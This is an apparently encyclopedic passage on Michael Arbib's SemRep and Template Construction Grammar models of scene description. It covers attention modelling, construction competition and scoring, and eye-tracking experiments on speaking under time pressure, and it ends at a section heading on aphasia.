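# SemRep and Template Construction Grammar: Michael Arbib's models of how people describe what they see

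## The theory: schemas, attention and the minimal subscene

SemRep and Template Construction Grammar are linked computational models of how a person looks at a scene and puts it into words. Michael Arbib, a computer scientist and brain theorist, developed them at the University of Southern California from the mid-2000s with Laurent Itti, a specialist in visual attention, and two doctoral students, Jinyong Lee and Victor Barrès. SemRep, short for semantic representation, is a graph of what a viewer has picked out of a scene. Template Construction Grammar (TCG) turns that graph into an utterance using constructions, which are learned pairings of form and meaning. Both models grew out of an older theory of perception and action and an account of attention that Itti and Arbib had already developed.

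The visual system analyses much of a scene in parallel, but people describe the scene one word at a time. To connect the two processes, Itti and Arbib (2006), in *Attention and the Minimal Subscene*, proposed a "middle ground representation" that links an agent to objects or other people through an action. They considered only two uses of language, describing a visible scene and answering a question about it. They also thought the contrast between parallel vision and serial language too simple. Hearing also begins with parallel analysis, across sound frequencies, and looking is partly serial because gaze and attention move from place to place. They argued that, beyond this early analysis, vision and language both produce sequences, of fixations and words respectively.

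Vidhya Navalpakkam, a fifth researcher, was the main builder of the first running program, which dealt only with attention, and published the results with Itti in 2005. The 2006 chapter set out the wider theory and included some pilot eye-tracking. Arbib and Lee introduced SemRep in *Vision and Action in the Language-Ready Brain* (2007), which described the grammar as still under implementation. Their *Describing visual scenes* (2008) developed the same proposal for brain researchers. Lee wrote the program that produces sentences and reported its runs, along with two eye-tracking experiments, in a doctoral thesis, *Linking Eyes to Mouth* (2012).

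Barrès continued the work and addressed understanding as well as speaking. *Template Construction Grammar* (Barrès and Lee, 2013) extended the theory conceptually to agrammatic aphasia, a language disorder after brain damage in which grammatical structure suffers more than the use of content words. In the same year, Barrès and Arbib (2013) presented a running model of how such patients match sentences to pictures. The last large work is another thesis, *Schema Architecture for Language-Vision InterActions* (Barrès, 2017), which treats production and comprehension within one architecture, SALVIA.

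### Schemas and the VISIONS program

SemRep and Template Construction Grammar both build on Arbib's schema theory. A schema is a unit of knowledge and processing, such as how to recognise a chair or how to grasp a cup. It is defined by its function rather than its location in the brain, as one schema may draw on several brain regions and a region may contribute to several schemas. A modeller can therefore start with behaviour observed from the outside and bring in evidence from brain damage or brain imaging later.

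Some schemas recognise things, some control movements, and others coordinate the two. Lee uses the example of an apple. Someone about to peel it needs to know its size and how hard its skin is, while someone choosing it at a market cares about ripeness. On this view, no single apple schema links every way of seeing an apple to everything one might do with it. People perceive what their current action requires, and they put only a little of that into words.

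Recognising an object creates a schema instance in working memory, an active copy of the schema that is tied to one part of the scene and has a confidence level. A room with three chairs yields three instances of the same chair schema, each with its own values for details such as orientation or armrest height. Several instances may also apply to the same region, and the theory selects among them through competition and cooperation. Lee gives the example of a drawing that could be either an ice-cream cone or a tree. "Foliage" for the upper part and "trunk" for the lower part raise each other's confidence, as do "ice cream" and "cone". But "foliage" and "ice cream" compete for the upper region, so each lowers the other's confidence. After many rounds of adjustment, one pair dominates and the other drops out.

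The competition between alliances may not produce a winner. Barrès discusses the figure that looks like a duck or a rabbit, where the two alliances are equally strong and the interpretation may flip back and forth. A carrot drawn near the rabbit's mouth breaks the tie. In this kind of model, context such as the carrot is one more instance with its own links of support.

VISIONS, a scene-analysis program from the 1980s, showed that the idea could be implemented on a computer. It labelled the regions of outdoor photographs as sky, tree, house, road and so on. Low-level routines first divided the image into regions and recorded the colour, texture, shape, size and location of each. The program then compared these regions with object schemas from long-term memory. Each schema contained knowledge of what counted as evidence for and against its object being present, strategies for applying that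 knowledge, and a function that converted the evidence into a confidence value. If there was enough evidence, the program added an instance of the schema to working memory.

If a region below the sky looks like a roof, the roof instance activates the house schema, which makes the program look for a wall in the region underneath. If the colours and edges there fit this wall hypothesis, wall and roof each raise the program's confidence in the other. If they don't, its confidence in the wall falls. A hypothesis can also change the first division of the image, for instance by splitting a large region that seems to contain two objects. Information passes back and forth between image and interpretation until the labels stop changing.

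Lee called this program "ancient" but chose it as the motivating example because its scheme can also be applied to language. A grammar can hold a large but finite stock of constructions, much as VISIONS held a stock of schemas, and constructions can compete to cover a meaning as schemas compete to cover an image. The 1970s speech-understanding system HEARSAY was a precedent, with candidate phonemes, words and phrases competing to account for stretches of sound.

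VISIONS fell short of what a theory of description needs, though. Its designers told it in advance what kind of scene to expect. It handled only still images and had no schemas for actions, so it could find a person and a hammer but could not recognize that the person was hammering. Arbib and Lee also note that it had so few schemas that it didn't need strict rules for when to apply them. In a richer world, where thousands of schemas might apply, a system needs a way to choose which part of the image to process next and how to process it.

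### The minimal subscene

Arbib's theory of scene description starts from who is doing what to whom because of the Mirror System Hypothesis, which he developed with the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti. It holds that language evolved from the machinery for performing and recognising hand actions. They based it on mirror neurons in macaque monkeys, which fire both when the animal grasps something and when it watches another do so. These neurons are in a brain area whose human counterpart is part of Broca's area, a region normally associated with speech. Arbib later added pantomime and early manual and vocal signs as intermediate steps. The programs do not simulate mirror neurons and could still work if the hypothesis were wrong.

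Itti and Arbib chose as their unit the minimal subscene, which consists of an agent, an action, and the objects or other agents involved, assembled around whichever of them first caught the viewer's attention. If Harry is hammering a nail, a viewer can start from Harry, the swing of his arm or the nail and end up with the same content. A viewer who notices Harry first has the agent and must find out what he is doing and to what, so attention moves to his swinging arm and then to the nail. A viewer who notices the swing first has the action and must find out who is swinging and what the hammer strikes. A viewer who notices the nail first must find out what is being done to it and then who is doing it.

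That last point separates TCG from a close rival, Alistair Knott's proposal that the sequence of attention to a scene translates directly into the operations that build the sentence's syntax. Lee explains that the grammar in TCG works from the contents of working memory, not from the eye movements that put them there. A viewer who saw the nail before Harry can still begin the sentence with "Harry". Lee also argues that this arrangement works better for complex sentences, in which one structure sits inside another.

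After assembling the minimal subscene, the viewer may extend it by noticing, for example, that the hammer is too small for the job, that Harry is wearing a blue shirt, or that someone beside Harry is holding a picture ready to hang. Itti and Arbib call the extended version an anchored subscene because each new detail or related element attaches to what the viewer has already assembled. The extension ends when the viewer loses interest or runs out of time, or when something elsewhere captures the viewer's attention and starts a new subscene.

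Two people looking at the same scene may therefore form different subscenes, because they have different purposes and have already looked at different things. One wants to see whether Harry is using the right tool and extends the subscene to the hammer, while the other wonders who the helper is and may hardly notice the nail. The classic evidence that purpose matters comes from Alfred Yarbus, who in the 1960s recorded people's eye movements over a single picture of a family. The path of their gaze changed markedly when, instead of viewing the picture freely, they were asked to judge the family's material circumstances or the people's ages. These recordings support the claim that a task redirects attention, but they don't show whether viewers organize what they see into units of agent, action and object.

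### Choosing where to look

To build a subscene, a system must decide where to look next. VITRA, a program from the early 1990s that produced live commentary on televised soccer, avoided this decision by tracking all 22 players from an overhead view and trying to recognise every action it knew at the same time. In *Attention and Scene Understanding*, Navalpakkam, Arbib and Itti (2004) called its results very impressive but judged that the amount of computation it needed confined it to one highly structured setting. They wanted a model that takes in a scene selectively, as people do.

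They started from salience, which is how strongly a location draws the eye through visual features such as contrast, colour or motion, whatever the viewer's task. In 1985, Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed that the brain computes separate maps of the visual field for features such as colour, brightness and orientation, and combines them into a single salience map. Attention then moves to locations in decreasing order of salience. Itti and Koch implemented this in a program where a location scores highly when it differs from its surroundings, so a red coat stands out in a grey crowd but not among other red coats.

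Salience alone cannot explain Yarbus's results, because the gaze changed while the picture, and therefore the salience of every point in it, stayed the same. Itti and Arbib's attention model, SVSS (Salience, Vision and Symbolic Schemas), therefore adds the influence of the task. The model runs in four phases, which Navalpakkam and colleagues explained using the question of what a man in a scene is eating.

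The first phase takes place before the image arrives, with "eyes closed". The user enters the task as keywords, each with a number for its relevance. If the task concerns eating, the model uses its long-term memory that eating involves the mouth, hands and food, and might choose the hand as its first target. It then retrieves the visual features it has learned for hands and gives them extra weight in the early visual system.

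In the second phase the eyes open and the model computes its feature maps. Because of the added weight, places that share the target's features now come out as more salient than they otherwise would. The model also keeps a second map of the scene, the task relevance map, which records how much each location matters to the current task. It multiplies the two maps point by point:

attention guidance = salience × task relevance

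Attention goes to the location with the highest product. The selection is mechanical, because any knowledge that guides it has already gone into the two maps.

The model multiplies salience by relevance, so a vivid object can lose attention if it is irrelevant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brightly coloured chair has a salience of 0.8 and the man's hand 0.5. Before the model recognises anything, relevance is 1.0 everywhere, so the chair wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Once the model recognises the chair, which has no bearing on eating, relevance at that location drops to, say, 0.1. The product there falls to 0.08 and the hand wins. A location with zero relevance could never win, however vivid it was. If the model added the two maps instead, a sufficiently bright distractor could keep winning.

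In the third phase, recognition, the model gathers the features at the attended location, compares them with objects in long-term memory, and estimates how relevant the recognised object is to the task. In the fourth phase, it records in working memory that it has found the hand and stores the location's relevance in the relevance map. A separate mechanism, inhibition of return, suppresses the location just visited so that attention can move on. The model then picks its next target and repeats the last three phases until it has finished the task.

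Navalpakkam and colleagues also hypothesized where these maps lie in the brain, based on recordings from macaques. The salience map might be in the posterior parietal cortex, the task relevance map in the prefrontal cortex, and the combined map possibly in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements.

### What the prototype did

*Modeling the influence of task on attention* (Navalpakkam and Itti, 2005) describes a program that implemented part of this design. In its main test, the program searched for a single target in 343 natural and synthetic images. When it weighted the target's features in advance, it detected the target more than twice as fast on average as it did with salience alone. In a second test, it had to find several targets one after another in each of 28 natural images, and recognition and both kinds of memory contributed to its speed. In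 the third, it processed a video filmed from a car on a highway and learned a map of where other cars were likely to appear.

Navalpakkam and Itti also found that the model's performance was consistent with data on human search. People find a green item among red ones almost at once, but take longer to find a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, where only the combination of colour and orientation identifies the target. This match is better evidence that the model resembles human vision than the doubling of speed, since almost any search program should improve when given a description of its target.

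The prototype was much narrower than the theory around it. The researchers wrote its small store of knowledge about objects, actors and actions by hand. It recognised objects from a simple list of visual features at the attended spot. These were the same low-level features that guided attention, and they are a weak basis for telling apart objects of similar colour and outline. Tasks were entered as keywords with numbers attached, so the program did not have to process questions or produce answers in language. Like VISIONS before it, the prototype did not compute the gist of a scene, the rough impression of "kitchen" or "busy street" that people form within about 150 milliseconds and that can guide the first glance.

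The omission that matters most for the minimal subscene is the step in which a partly relevant object directs attention to a better place nearby. For example, having found the man's eyes, the model should look down to the mouth or hand. Navalpakkam and colleagues included this step in their design but listed it as not implemented. The same step leads a viewer from Harry to the moving arm and on to the nail. The three tests required the program to find things and learn where they tend to be, but not to recognise an action. The evidence from the prototype therefore supports the account of how a task steers attention, while the assembly of agent, action and object into a subscene remained a proposal.

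Lee later explained how a SemRep might arise from vision and reviewed the evidence for it, but did not model the process that builds one. The language program started with a graph that had already been built.

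## SemRep and Template Construction Grammar: definitions and computer runs

Template Construction Grammar gets all its information about a scene from the SemRep graph. Arbib and Lee defined this graph in 2008 with two kinds of node. An object node stands for a person or thing. It points to the region of the scene where the viewer found that person or thing, and to the schema used to interpret that region. An attribute node describes a single object node, such as "tall" for a man called John. Labelled edges between object nodes represent relations, including positions such as "left of", part-whole relations and actions. A node may also have a significance value, a number for how much the speaker wants to emphasise it.

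Their main example is a still from a Korean television programme in which a woman in a blue dress hits a man. The graph has object nodes for the woman, the man and the dress, attribute nodes for "pretty" and "blue", and edges for hitting and wearing. These labels are concepts rather than words, so YOUNG FEMALE could be expressed as "girl", "woman" or even "kid". A different grammar could turn the same graph into a sentence in another language.

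A SemRep doesn't have to match the image closely. A SemRep for a man with a missing arm needs a node for the arm, although no arm is visible. The SemRep graph for "Jack kicks a ball into the net" can leave out the ball's flight, since listeners can infer it.

In the 2012 thesis, Lee changed actions from edges to nodes. Hitting became a node with an AGENT link to the woman and a PATIENT link to the man. An edge joins only two nodes, so it can't include the third participant in an act of giving, and nothing else can attach to it. With action nodes, Lee's grammar could locate a whole event in a boxing ring or join two events with "while". The woman-in-blue graph now has seven nodes and six links.

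### What a construction contains

Construction grammar grew out of the study of idioms. General rules don't explain why "kick the bucket" means to die, so grammars usually treated such phrases as exceptions. In 1988 the linguist Charles Fillmore and colleagues suggested that the tools they used for idioms could describe the rest of grammar. In this approach, words, idioms and general sentence patterns are all constructions, and speakers combine them to make sentences.

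A construction in TCG has a name, a class and a template. The name is only a label for the modeller. The class is the type of expression the construction produces, such as a noun phrase or a sentence, and it determines which slots in other constructions the result can fill. The template pairs a meaning with a form. The meaning is a small graph in the same format as a SemRep, and the form is a sequence of words and empty slots. Each slot corresponds to part of the meaning graph and accepts only certain classes.

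In the construction behind "woman in blue", the meaning graph consists of a human, an act of wearing, an item of clothing and a colour. The form is a slot for the human, the word "in", and a slot for the colour. Wearing and clothing have no slots, because the phrase conveys both without naming them. The human node accepts any narrower concept, such as WOMAN or BOY. It is also the head of the construction, so "woman in blue" can go wherever the grammar allows a phrase about a woman.

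### From the graph to a sentence

Lee's program starts by comparing every construction with the newest part of the graph. Wherever the shape and the concepts match, it invokes the construction by placing an instance of it in working memory. The WOMAN node invokes the word "woman". The HIT node and its two links invoke the active pattern, the passive pattern, and the patterns for "woman who hit man" and "man who is hit by woman".

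Construction instances cooperate by filling each other's slots. For example, "pretty" and "woman" fill the slots of the adjective-noun pattern. The resulting phrase fills the human slot of the "in blue" construction, and "pretty woman in blue" then fills the subject slot of the active pattern. The program treats the nodes at slots as shared, so more than one construction can cover them.

Instances compete when they cover the same element and neither treats it as shared. The active and passive patterns both cover the links that make the woman the agent and the man the patient, so only one can remain. "In blue" also competes with "who wear blue dress". The program compares the best complete structure containing each competing instance, deletes the losing instance, and outputs the words of the winning structure in order. For this scene it printed "pretty woman in blue hit man". The 2008 version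 of the example, "A pretty woman in blue hits a man", used constructions for articles and verb endings that Lee's vocabulary lacks.

Lee's program lists all the possible combinations, scores them and eliminates the losers at once, whereas schema theory proposes that the competition settles gradually. Lee considered a network in which constructions would excite and inhibit each other, but judged it hard to manage because its behaviour depended heavily on the starting values and sometimes oscillated without settling. The program's runs therefore show how the constructions and the scoring rule work, but not the gradual settling that the theory proposes.

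### The scoring rule

Each construction instance receives a suitability score:

suitability = 100 × non-shared elements covered − syllables + 50 × preference

A structure's score is the sum of its constructions' scores. Preference is 1 for favoured sentence patterns, including the active, and 0 for the passive. The winning sentence, "Pretty woman in blue hit man", covers all thirteen elements and contains one favoured pattern, which gives it 1,350 points before the deduction for length. The formula refers to syllables, but the printed scores deduct one point per letter, so the winner, with 23 letters, scores 1,327. Its closest rival, "pretty woman who wear blue dress hit man", covers the same elements with 33 letters and scores 1,317. Counting syllables would give the same winner, by 1,342 to 1,340.

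With these weights, covering one more element outweighs up to a hundred extra syllables. Preference can outweigh up to fifty syllables but not an element, so length matters only when two structures are otherwise equal. A speaker built this way would mention everything in the graph whenever the grammar allowed it, however long the sentence became. Its sentences would be short only if the graph were small or if time or memory were limited. Lee set the weights by hand, so this order of priorities is an assumption of the model.

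### Focus and the passive

In Arbib and Lee's 2008 account, significance values determine whether the sentence is active or passive. If the woman has the higher value, the result is "A woman hit a man". If the man has it, the result is the passive "A man was hit by a woman". Focus could also change how the sentence describes her clothes. The model would produce "in blue" with more weight on the colour, and something like "a woman who wears a blue dress" with more weight on the dress or the wearing.

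Lee kept significance values in the definition of SemRep but left them out of the program. The active therefore always started 50 points ahead, and a passive could win only if it fitted words that the program had already produced. In one run, the program had printed "there is boy" before it perceived a kick. It continued with "who is kick-ed by..." because the boy was the one being kicked. The passive resulted from the order in which information arrived, not from the boy's significance.

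### The threshold of utterance

People often start talking before they have worked out a whole sentence. Lee represented this with the threshold of utterance, the limit on time and memory at which the model must speak:

threshold = min(available time, available memory)

The program limits the time since its last utterance, the number of construction instances in memory, and their total length in syllables. When it reaches any of these limits, or has nothing more to add to the graph, it reads out the best structure it has.

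Three principles determine what happens when the model produces an utterance early. Lee demonstrated them in a run that started with only a rough layout, in which something acts on something else, and required the model to produce an utterance at every step.

The premature production principle allows the program to start a sentence while some slots are still empty. The program reads out words until it reaches an empty slot. Here the first slot was empty, so it printed "uh...".

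Under the verbal guidance principle, the missing word determines where attention goes next. The man was the most salient region, but the active pattern needed a subject, so attention moved to the woman. The program then printed "woman...", "hit..." and "man" in successive steps.

The utterance continuity principle favours structures that continue what the program has just produced. The constructions the program has just used stay in memory a little longer. A new structure that continues the previous utterance gains 100 points for each component they share, while one that starts afresh loses 100 points for each component it repeats. When the program detected that the man was handsome, it therefore added "who is handsome" instead of starting a new sentence with "man is handsome".

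Lee then ran the woman-in-blue scene twice with the same input in the same order. The high-threshold run had no limits, while the low-threshold run required an utterance after every step. The first step produced nothing in either run.

| Step | New information | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | woman | "there is woman" | (silent) |
| 3 | hitting, man | "who hit man" | (silent) |
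| 4 | pretty | "woman is pretty" | (silent) |
| 5 | wearing, dress | "woman wear dress" | (silent) |
| 6 | blue | "which is blue" | "pretty woman in blue hit man" |

The scores at step 3 show how starting a description early affects the grammar of the rest. Without the continuity adjustment, "woman hit man" would have beaten "there is woman who hit man" by 539 to 529. But the program had already printed "there is woman", so the adjustment changed the scores to 439 and 729. At step 6, "in blue" similarly lost because the program had already printed "woman wear dress" and "which is blue" could continue it. Changing one time limit produced both a compact sentence and a string of fragments.

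Lee did the same with a photograph of two women fighting in a boxing ring. With a high threshold, the program printed "woman in green kick woman in blue in boxing ring while people watch". With a low one, it printed eight fragments, beginning with "woman wear dress" and "which is green". The two outputs resemble descriptions by two people, one of whom had to speak as quickly as possible. However, Lee designed the input so that the content and its order would match what these people had said, so only the difference in sentence structure came from the model. Lee also left both memory limits at infinity, so the runs tested only the part of the threshold that concerns time.

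### What Lee's program left out

Lee typed each scene into a text file as a set of ovals with positions and sizes, so the program did not analyse any images. For each oval, he gave the salience, the number of steps needed to perceive it, and the concepts and relations to be found there. In the file for the woman-in-blue scene, he had already specified that the woman was the agent of the hitting. The program's simple attention mechanism determined the order in which it read these entries, but Lee had done the difficult work of recognising people and actions.

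The vocabulary had 43 constructions, 25 of them words and 18 grammatical patterns. Lee wrote them all, although in the theory speakers learn constructions. The program also matched concepts by exact label or category membership, whereas in the theory matching depends on degrees of similarity.

Lee conceded that the number of combinations might explode with several hundred thousand constructions and a more complex scene. In the printed output of the high-threshold run, the number of candidate structures listed at each step rose from 1 to 6, 8, 14 and finally 25 as the graph grew from one element to thirteen, even though the program had already discarded many smaller structures that were contained in larger ones.

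Lee replied that people take in a scene gradually, so only a little of the graph changes at a time and competition keeps removing losers. This helps, but the 25 candidates arose in a run that already worked this way. Lee also suggested storing constructions in a neural network that could retrieve any of them in constant time, however many there were. That would speed up the search for matching constructions, but the program would still have to deal with all the ways of combining them.

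### What SALVIA changed

Barrès described the production side of SALVIA in a 2017 paper on TCG. The new program implements the network of competing and cooperating constructions that Lee had set aside. An instance's activation level, which measures confidence in it, also depends on how active its part of the graph is. The program removes any instance whose level drops too low.

Focus now has the role that Arbib and Lee proposed in 2008. The passive construction marks the patient as its focus, so it matches the graph better when the patient is highly active. In the main example, the program first receives the man, then the punch, and finally the woman who threw it. The passive construction is already ahead of the active one before the program receives the woman. With no time pressure, the program waits for the competition to settle and prints "man is punch -ed by girl" at step 602.

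When the program had to attempt an utterance every 200 steps, it printed "man is punch -ed by" at step 208 and "woman" at step 402. It had chosen a passive before it had any information about the agent, and the later word completed the sentence. The last words differed because two constructions for the same concept, "woman" and "girl", competed on equal terms.

Barrès also replaced Lee's scoring rule. The new score combines activation, the amount of meaning covered, brevity and continuity with the previous utterance. Each has an adjustable weight, and the four weights together represent a speaker's style. More weight on brevity gives shorter utterances, whereas Lee's rule used length only to break ties. The new rule is based on the idea that speakers look for an utterance good enough for the task at hand, whether or not that requires a polished sentence.

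The message in these runs was still a prepared sequence of graph updates, and the program handled word endings in only a very limited way. Barrès also noted that the SemRep format could express only a limited range of meanings, and that nobody had studied how the network would behave with a larger grammar. A grammar with many ways to say the same thing would create more competition relative to cooperation, which could change how the whole system behaves.

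### Other computational construction grammars

TCG closely resembles two other construction grammars that were designed for different purposes. Fluid Construction Grammar, developed by Luc Steels and Joachim De Beule, is used mainly to study how languages emerge and change as their users keep revising their grammars. It represents meanings as logical statements and uses the same rules for speaking and understanding. Embodied Construction Grammar, developed by Benjamin Bergen and Nancy Chang, models comprehension by turning a sentence into parameters for a mental simulation of the action described.

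Arbib and Lee argued that TCG's format is simpler. All its constructions, from single words to sentence patterns, have the same form, while Fluid Construction Grammar uses several types of rule and Embodied Construction Grammar relies on hierarchies of inherited definitions. TCG also handles relative clauses through ordinary slot-filling. Fluid Construction Grammar needs a special operator for such nested structures, and Lee noted that the published example for Embodied Construction Grammar, "Mary tossed me a drink", has no nested structure.

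Lee's other criticism was that both rivals manipulate symbols and so do not adequately connect language with perception and action. But the same is true of Lee's program. Its concepts are labels in a text file, linked only by statements such as "a woman is a human", and Lee described this part of the implementation as purely symbolic. Embodied Construction Grammar at least feeds the results of its analysis into a simulation of movement. TCG's closer connection to vision was in its design, where every node points to a region of the scene and to a perceptual schema.

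The 2008 paper said that work on Embodied Construction Grammar seemed to have stopped in 2003, but Jerome Feldman's later article, *Advances in Embodied Construction Grammar*, cites a 2016 system that used the approach for communication between people and robots.

Barrès was more modest than Lee in comparing TCG with its rivals, and described it as a deliberate simplification that built on their insights. It gave up some of their detail to study how a sentence takes shape while the message is still changing. While working on the thesis, Barrès visited Steels's team to learn from its experience. TCG still stored its constructions as an unconnected set, and the 2017 paper recommends that it adopt a network like the one in Fluid Construction Grammar, where using one construction makes related ones easier to retrieve.

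## What eye movements and aphasia show about the models

The programs can turn a prepared SemRep into a sentence, but their output cannot show that people work the same way. To find out, Arbib's group recorded where people looked and what they said, and later considered patients whose brain damage had impaired their grammar.

### Salience and meaning

Itti and Arbib's 2006 chapter included two pilot studies. In the first, Arbib narrated 12 video clips, and the things he mentioned were more salient than the things he left out. With only one observer, the pilot can show that the method works and that speech and salience went together for him, but not how much people differ. Arbib also knew the hypothesis, which may have affected what he thought was worth mentioning. It is also uncertain whether salience caused him to mention things. A person running across a video is both salient and important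 to the story, so a narrator who chose entirely by meaning would mention salient things too.

In the second pilot, nine observers watched 32 clips and named the minimal subscene of each one afterwards, so the results no longer depended on one informed observer. But because the observers were asked to name a minimal subscene, their answers could show which agent and action they chose, not whether they would have divided the scene that way unprompted.

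In *Meaning-based guidance of attention in scenes as revealed by meaning maps* (2017), John Henderson and Taylor Hayes separated the effects of meaning and salience on where people look. They asked people to rate how informative or recognisable small patches of photographs were when shown out of context, and combined the ratings into a map of each photograph. Meaning and salience overlapped heavily, but the meaning maps better predicted where other viewers looked, and salience explained little once the analysis took meaning into account. In 2018 Henderson, Hayes and two colleagues found that meaning also predicted gaze better than salience when people described scenes aloud.

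These results weaken the case for salience as the main guide to what people look at and mention. They are less of a problem for Itti and Arbib's full attention model, which multiplies salience by task relevance. However, relevance in that model comes from a stated task and from objects the program has already recognised, whereas Henderson and Hayes's viewers looked at meaningful regions with no particular object to find.

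### Speaking under time pressure

Lee's experiments tested whether speakers who must talk quickly produce shorter and looser sentences, as they should if speakers have a threshold of utterance. Most earlier studies had used simple line drawings and restricted speakers to one sentence pattern. Lee used colour photographs of busy real scenes and let people describe them however they liked.

In Experiment 1, eight undergraduates each described eight photographs. For half the photographs, the "online" task, they had 15 seconds to describe the photograph as quickly as possible while looking at it. For the other half, the "offline" task, they looked in silence for 10 seconds and then had 10 seconds to describe it from memory. Sentences averaged 9.17 words online and 11.67 offline, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.047). The tasks differed in more than time, since offline speakers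 had inspected the whole scene before they began to speak.

Fluency hardly changed, with 9.89 words per pause online and 10.42 offline. This counts against part of the prediction, because a low threshold makes the program stop at empty slots. Lee suggested that pausing may be a personal habit, or that stronger pressure would have affected it.

Two of the model's other principles received indirect support. Only 22 of the 285 pauses led to a grammatical break. Speakers usually continued by adding a relative clause or an "-ing" clause, as the utterance continuity principle predicts, although Lee accepted that a similar principle might explain this equally well. Fixations were slightly longer online, at 0.22 seconds against 0.20. Lee took this as limited evidence for verbal guidance, the idea that a missing word directs attention. But people may simply look longer at an object while they retrieve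 its name, and the measurement does not show that a missing word determined where they looked.

Experiment 2 was a cleaner comparison because only the instruction differed between conditions. Fifteen undergraduates described eight photographs, with no time limit and with each picture staying in view. The instruction was either to describe the scene "as quickly as possible" or to take as much time as needed. Four photographs were "event scenes", dominated by an action such as a punch or a kiss. The other four were "theme scenes", such as a wedding or a car show, where the overall situation stood out more than any one action.

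Two raters scored the 120 descriptions on two measures, core words and embedded structures. Core words convey the content of the scene, so "it seems like there's a man" contains only one. Embedded structures are phrases or clauses inside another structure. "Wearing a green dress" counts in "a woman wearing a green dress is kicking a woman", but not at the end of a sentence, where the speaker might have tacked it on.

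| Measure | Quick task | Free task |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before speaking | 1.66 | 3.93 |
| Core words per sentence | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| Embedded structures per sentence | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| First utterances giving the theme, theme scenes | 63% | 73% |
| First utterances giving the theme, event scenes | 24% | 44% |

The difference in core words was large and appeared in both kinds of scene. The difference in embedding was weaker (p = 0.038). When Lee analysed the two kinds of scene separately, the embedding difference stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant in either. People with more time put more content into each sentence, but it is less certain that they also built more complex sentences. The tests treated each condition's 60 descriptions as separate observations, although each speaker gave several, so the exact p-values deserve little weight.

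Barrès later ran SALVIA 1,300 times at ten levels of time pressure. It reproduced the effects on both measures without being tuned to the experimental results. Barrès considered the similar pattern more important than a close numerical match, and recommended testing people at more than two levels of pressure. The agreement supports the model, but almost any theory in which planning takes time would predict that hurried speakers say less per sentence.

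### What speakers mentioned first

Lee also studied how much of a scene speakers take in at first. This can't be measured directly, so Lee sorted their first utterances into those that gave the theme of the whole scene, such as "it looks like it's a boxing match", and those about a particular actor or action. In Experiment 2, 68% of first utterances about theme scenes gave the theme, compared with 33% for event scenes. In Experiment 1, the figures were 75% and 12.5%.

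Gaze showed a similar pattern. In Experiment 2, before speaking, viewers spent 63% of their fixation time on the main actors and actions in event scenes and 51% in theme scenes. When Lee analysed the two tasks separately, this difference was significant only in the free task. Lee suggested that hurried speakers got the theme from the gist of the scene, without inspecting all of it.

These results are weaker evidence about subscenes than they appear. The theme stood out in the photographs used as theme scenes, as 19 raters confirmed, so it's not surprising that speakers mentioned it.

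Lee's reasoning also leads to two different predictions. Lee argued that speakers begin with a wide description when an event is easy to recognise and a narrow one when it is difficult. But Lee also characterised theme scenes as those in which the relationships between the actors are hard to recognise, and speakers began with wide descriptions of these scenes. The results make sense if the width of the first description depends on how easily people recognise the overall situation. They do not support the claim that a difficult event makes speakers start with a small part of the scene, a claim Lee needed to settle a larger dispute.

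### Understanding the event before speaking

Psycholinguists disagree about how much of an event speakers understand before they start to form a sentence. In 2000, Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock tracked the eyes of people describing line drawings of simple events. At first, the speakers' eyes moved much like those of people who only had to understand the drawings. The speakers then chose the subject of the sentence based on what was happening, not on which character was most salient. Griffin and Bock concluded that people grasp the event as a whole before they form the sentence. Lee calls this the structural view.

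Lila Gleitman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2007. Just before a drawing appeared, they flashed a cue for 60 to 80 milliseconds to draw attention to one of the characters. Speakers tended to mention first whatever they had attended to first. The researchers found no evidence for an initial stage in which people take in the event before they start putting it into words. On this incremental view, people build the sentence piece by piece as they look.

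Knott's model connects looking and grammar even more directly. It adopts a version of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist syntax and maps the structure of a clause onto the sequence of attention and movement by which someone perceives or performs an action. Itti and Arbib answered that different orders of looking can lead to the same subscene, as with Harry and the nail.

Lee proposed that a single mechanism produces both the structural and the incremental pattern. With a low threshold, the model produces words as soon as they are available. If the characters are easy to name but the event is unclear, the sentence starts with the name of whoever the speaker noticed first and continues from there. If the event is clear first, a sentence pattern is available before the names, and its empty subject slot directs attention. With a high threshold, the model produces nothing until it has represented the whole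 event, so the order of looking has little effect.

Lee cites independent evidence that speakers can change strategy. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets asked people to say the answers to sums. Without a deadline, people worked out the answer before speaking. When they had to start speaking before a countdown ended, they did some of the calculation while talking.

A 2009 study by Stefanie Kuchinsky matches Lee's proposal most closely. Kuchinsky flashed similar cues before four kinds of scene. The cue affected which character became the subject of the sentence only when the event was hard to understand and the characters were easy to name. Lee's account predicts the incremental pattern for only this combination when speakers are told to be quick, as Kuchinsky's were. However, Lee applied the account to results that already existed. Kuchinsky also analysed only sentences with both an agent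 and a patient, such as "the woman is speaking to an audience". These made up 87% of responses when both the event and the characters were easy, but only 58% in the condition where the cue had an effect.

Lee's account explains the original dispute less well. As Lee notes, neither Griffin and Bock nor Gleitman and colleagues put speakers under time pressure. If that means a high threshold, the account predicts the structural pattern in both studies, yet Gleitman and colleagues found an effect of the cue. Lee attributes the difference to Gleitman and colleagues' drawings, which were more ambiguous. But ambiguity produces the incremental pattern only when the threshold is low, so their speakers must have had a low threshold for some other reason. Without a separate measure of the threshold, the account can fit either result.

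Lee's experiments fit the single-mechanism claim but do not test it. They show that time pressure affects sentences, but Lee did not cue attention, vary the difficulty of events and characters separately, or analyse whether the first thing a speaker looked at became the subject. A direct test would repeat Kuchinsky's experiment with and without time pressure. If Lee is right, the effect of the cue should disappear when speakers can take their time.

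Barrès simulated one of Kuchinsky's difficult events, a woman talking to an audience, with the cue on the woman. Under pressure, the cue determined the first word, as SALVIA looked at the woman first and printed "lady", then added "talk to" and "people" as it took in the rest. Without pressure, it took in the whole scene before printing "woman talk to people", so the order of looking made no difference. As Barrès pointed out, the woman still came first in that run because the program was biased toward the active voice and its input already described the event as talking, not listening. Both sentences therefore have the same subject, so the example does not reproduce the change of subject that Kuchinsky measured.

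Lee called the earlier simulations preliminary because they did not use the timing of people's actual eye movements. In 2013, Barrès and Lee listed a paper on the experiments as in preparation, but in 2017 Barrès still referred readers to Lee's thesis for the full results.

### Understanding sentences after brain damage

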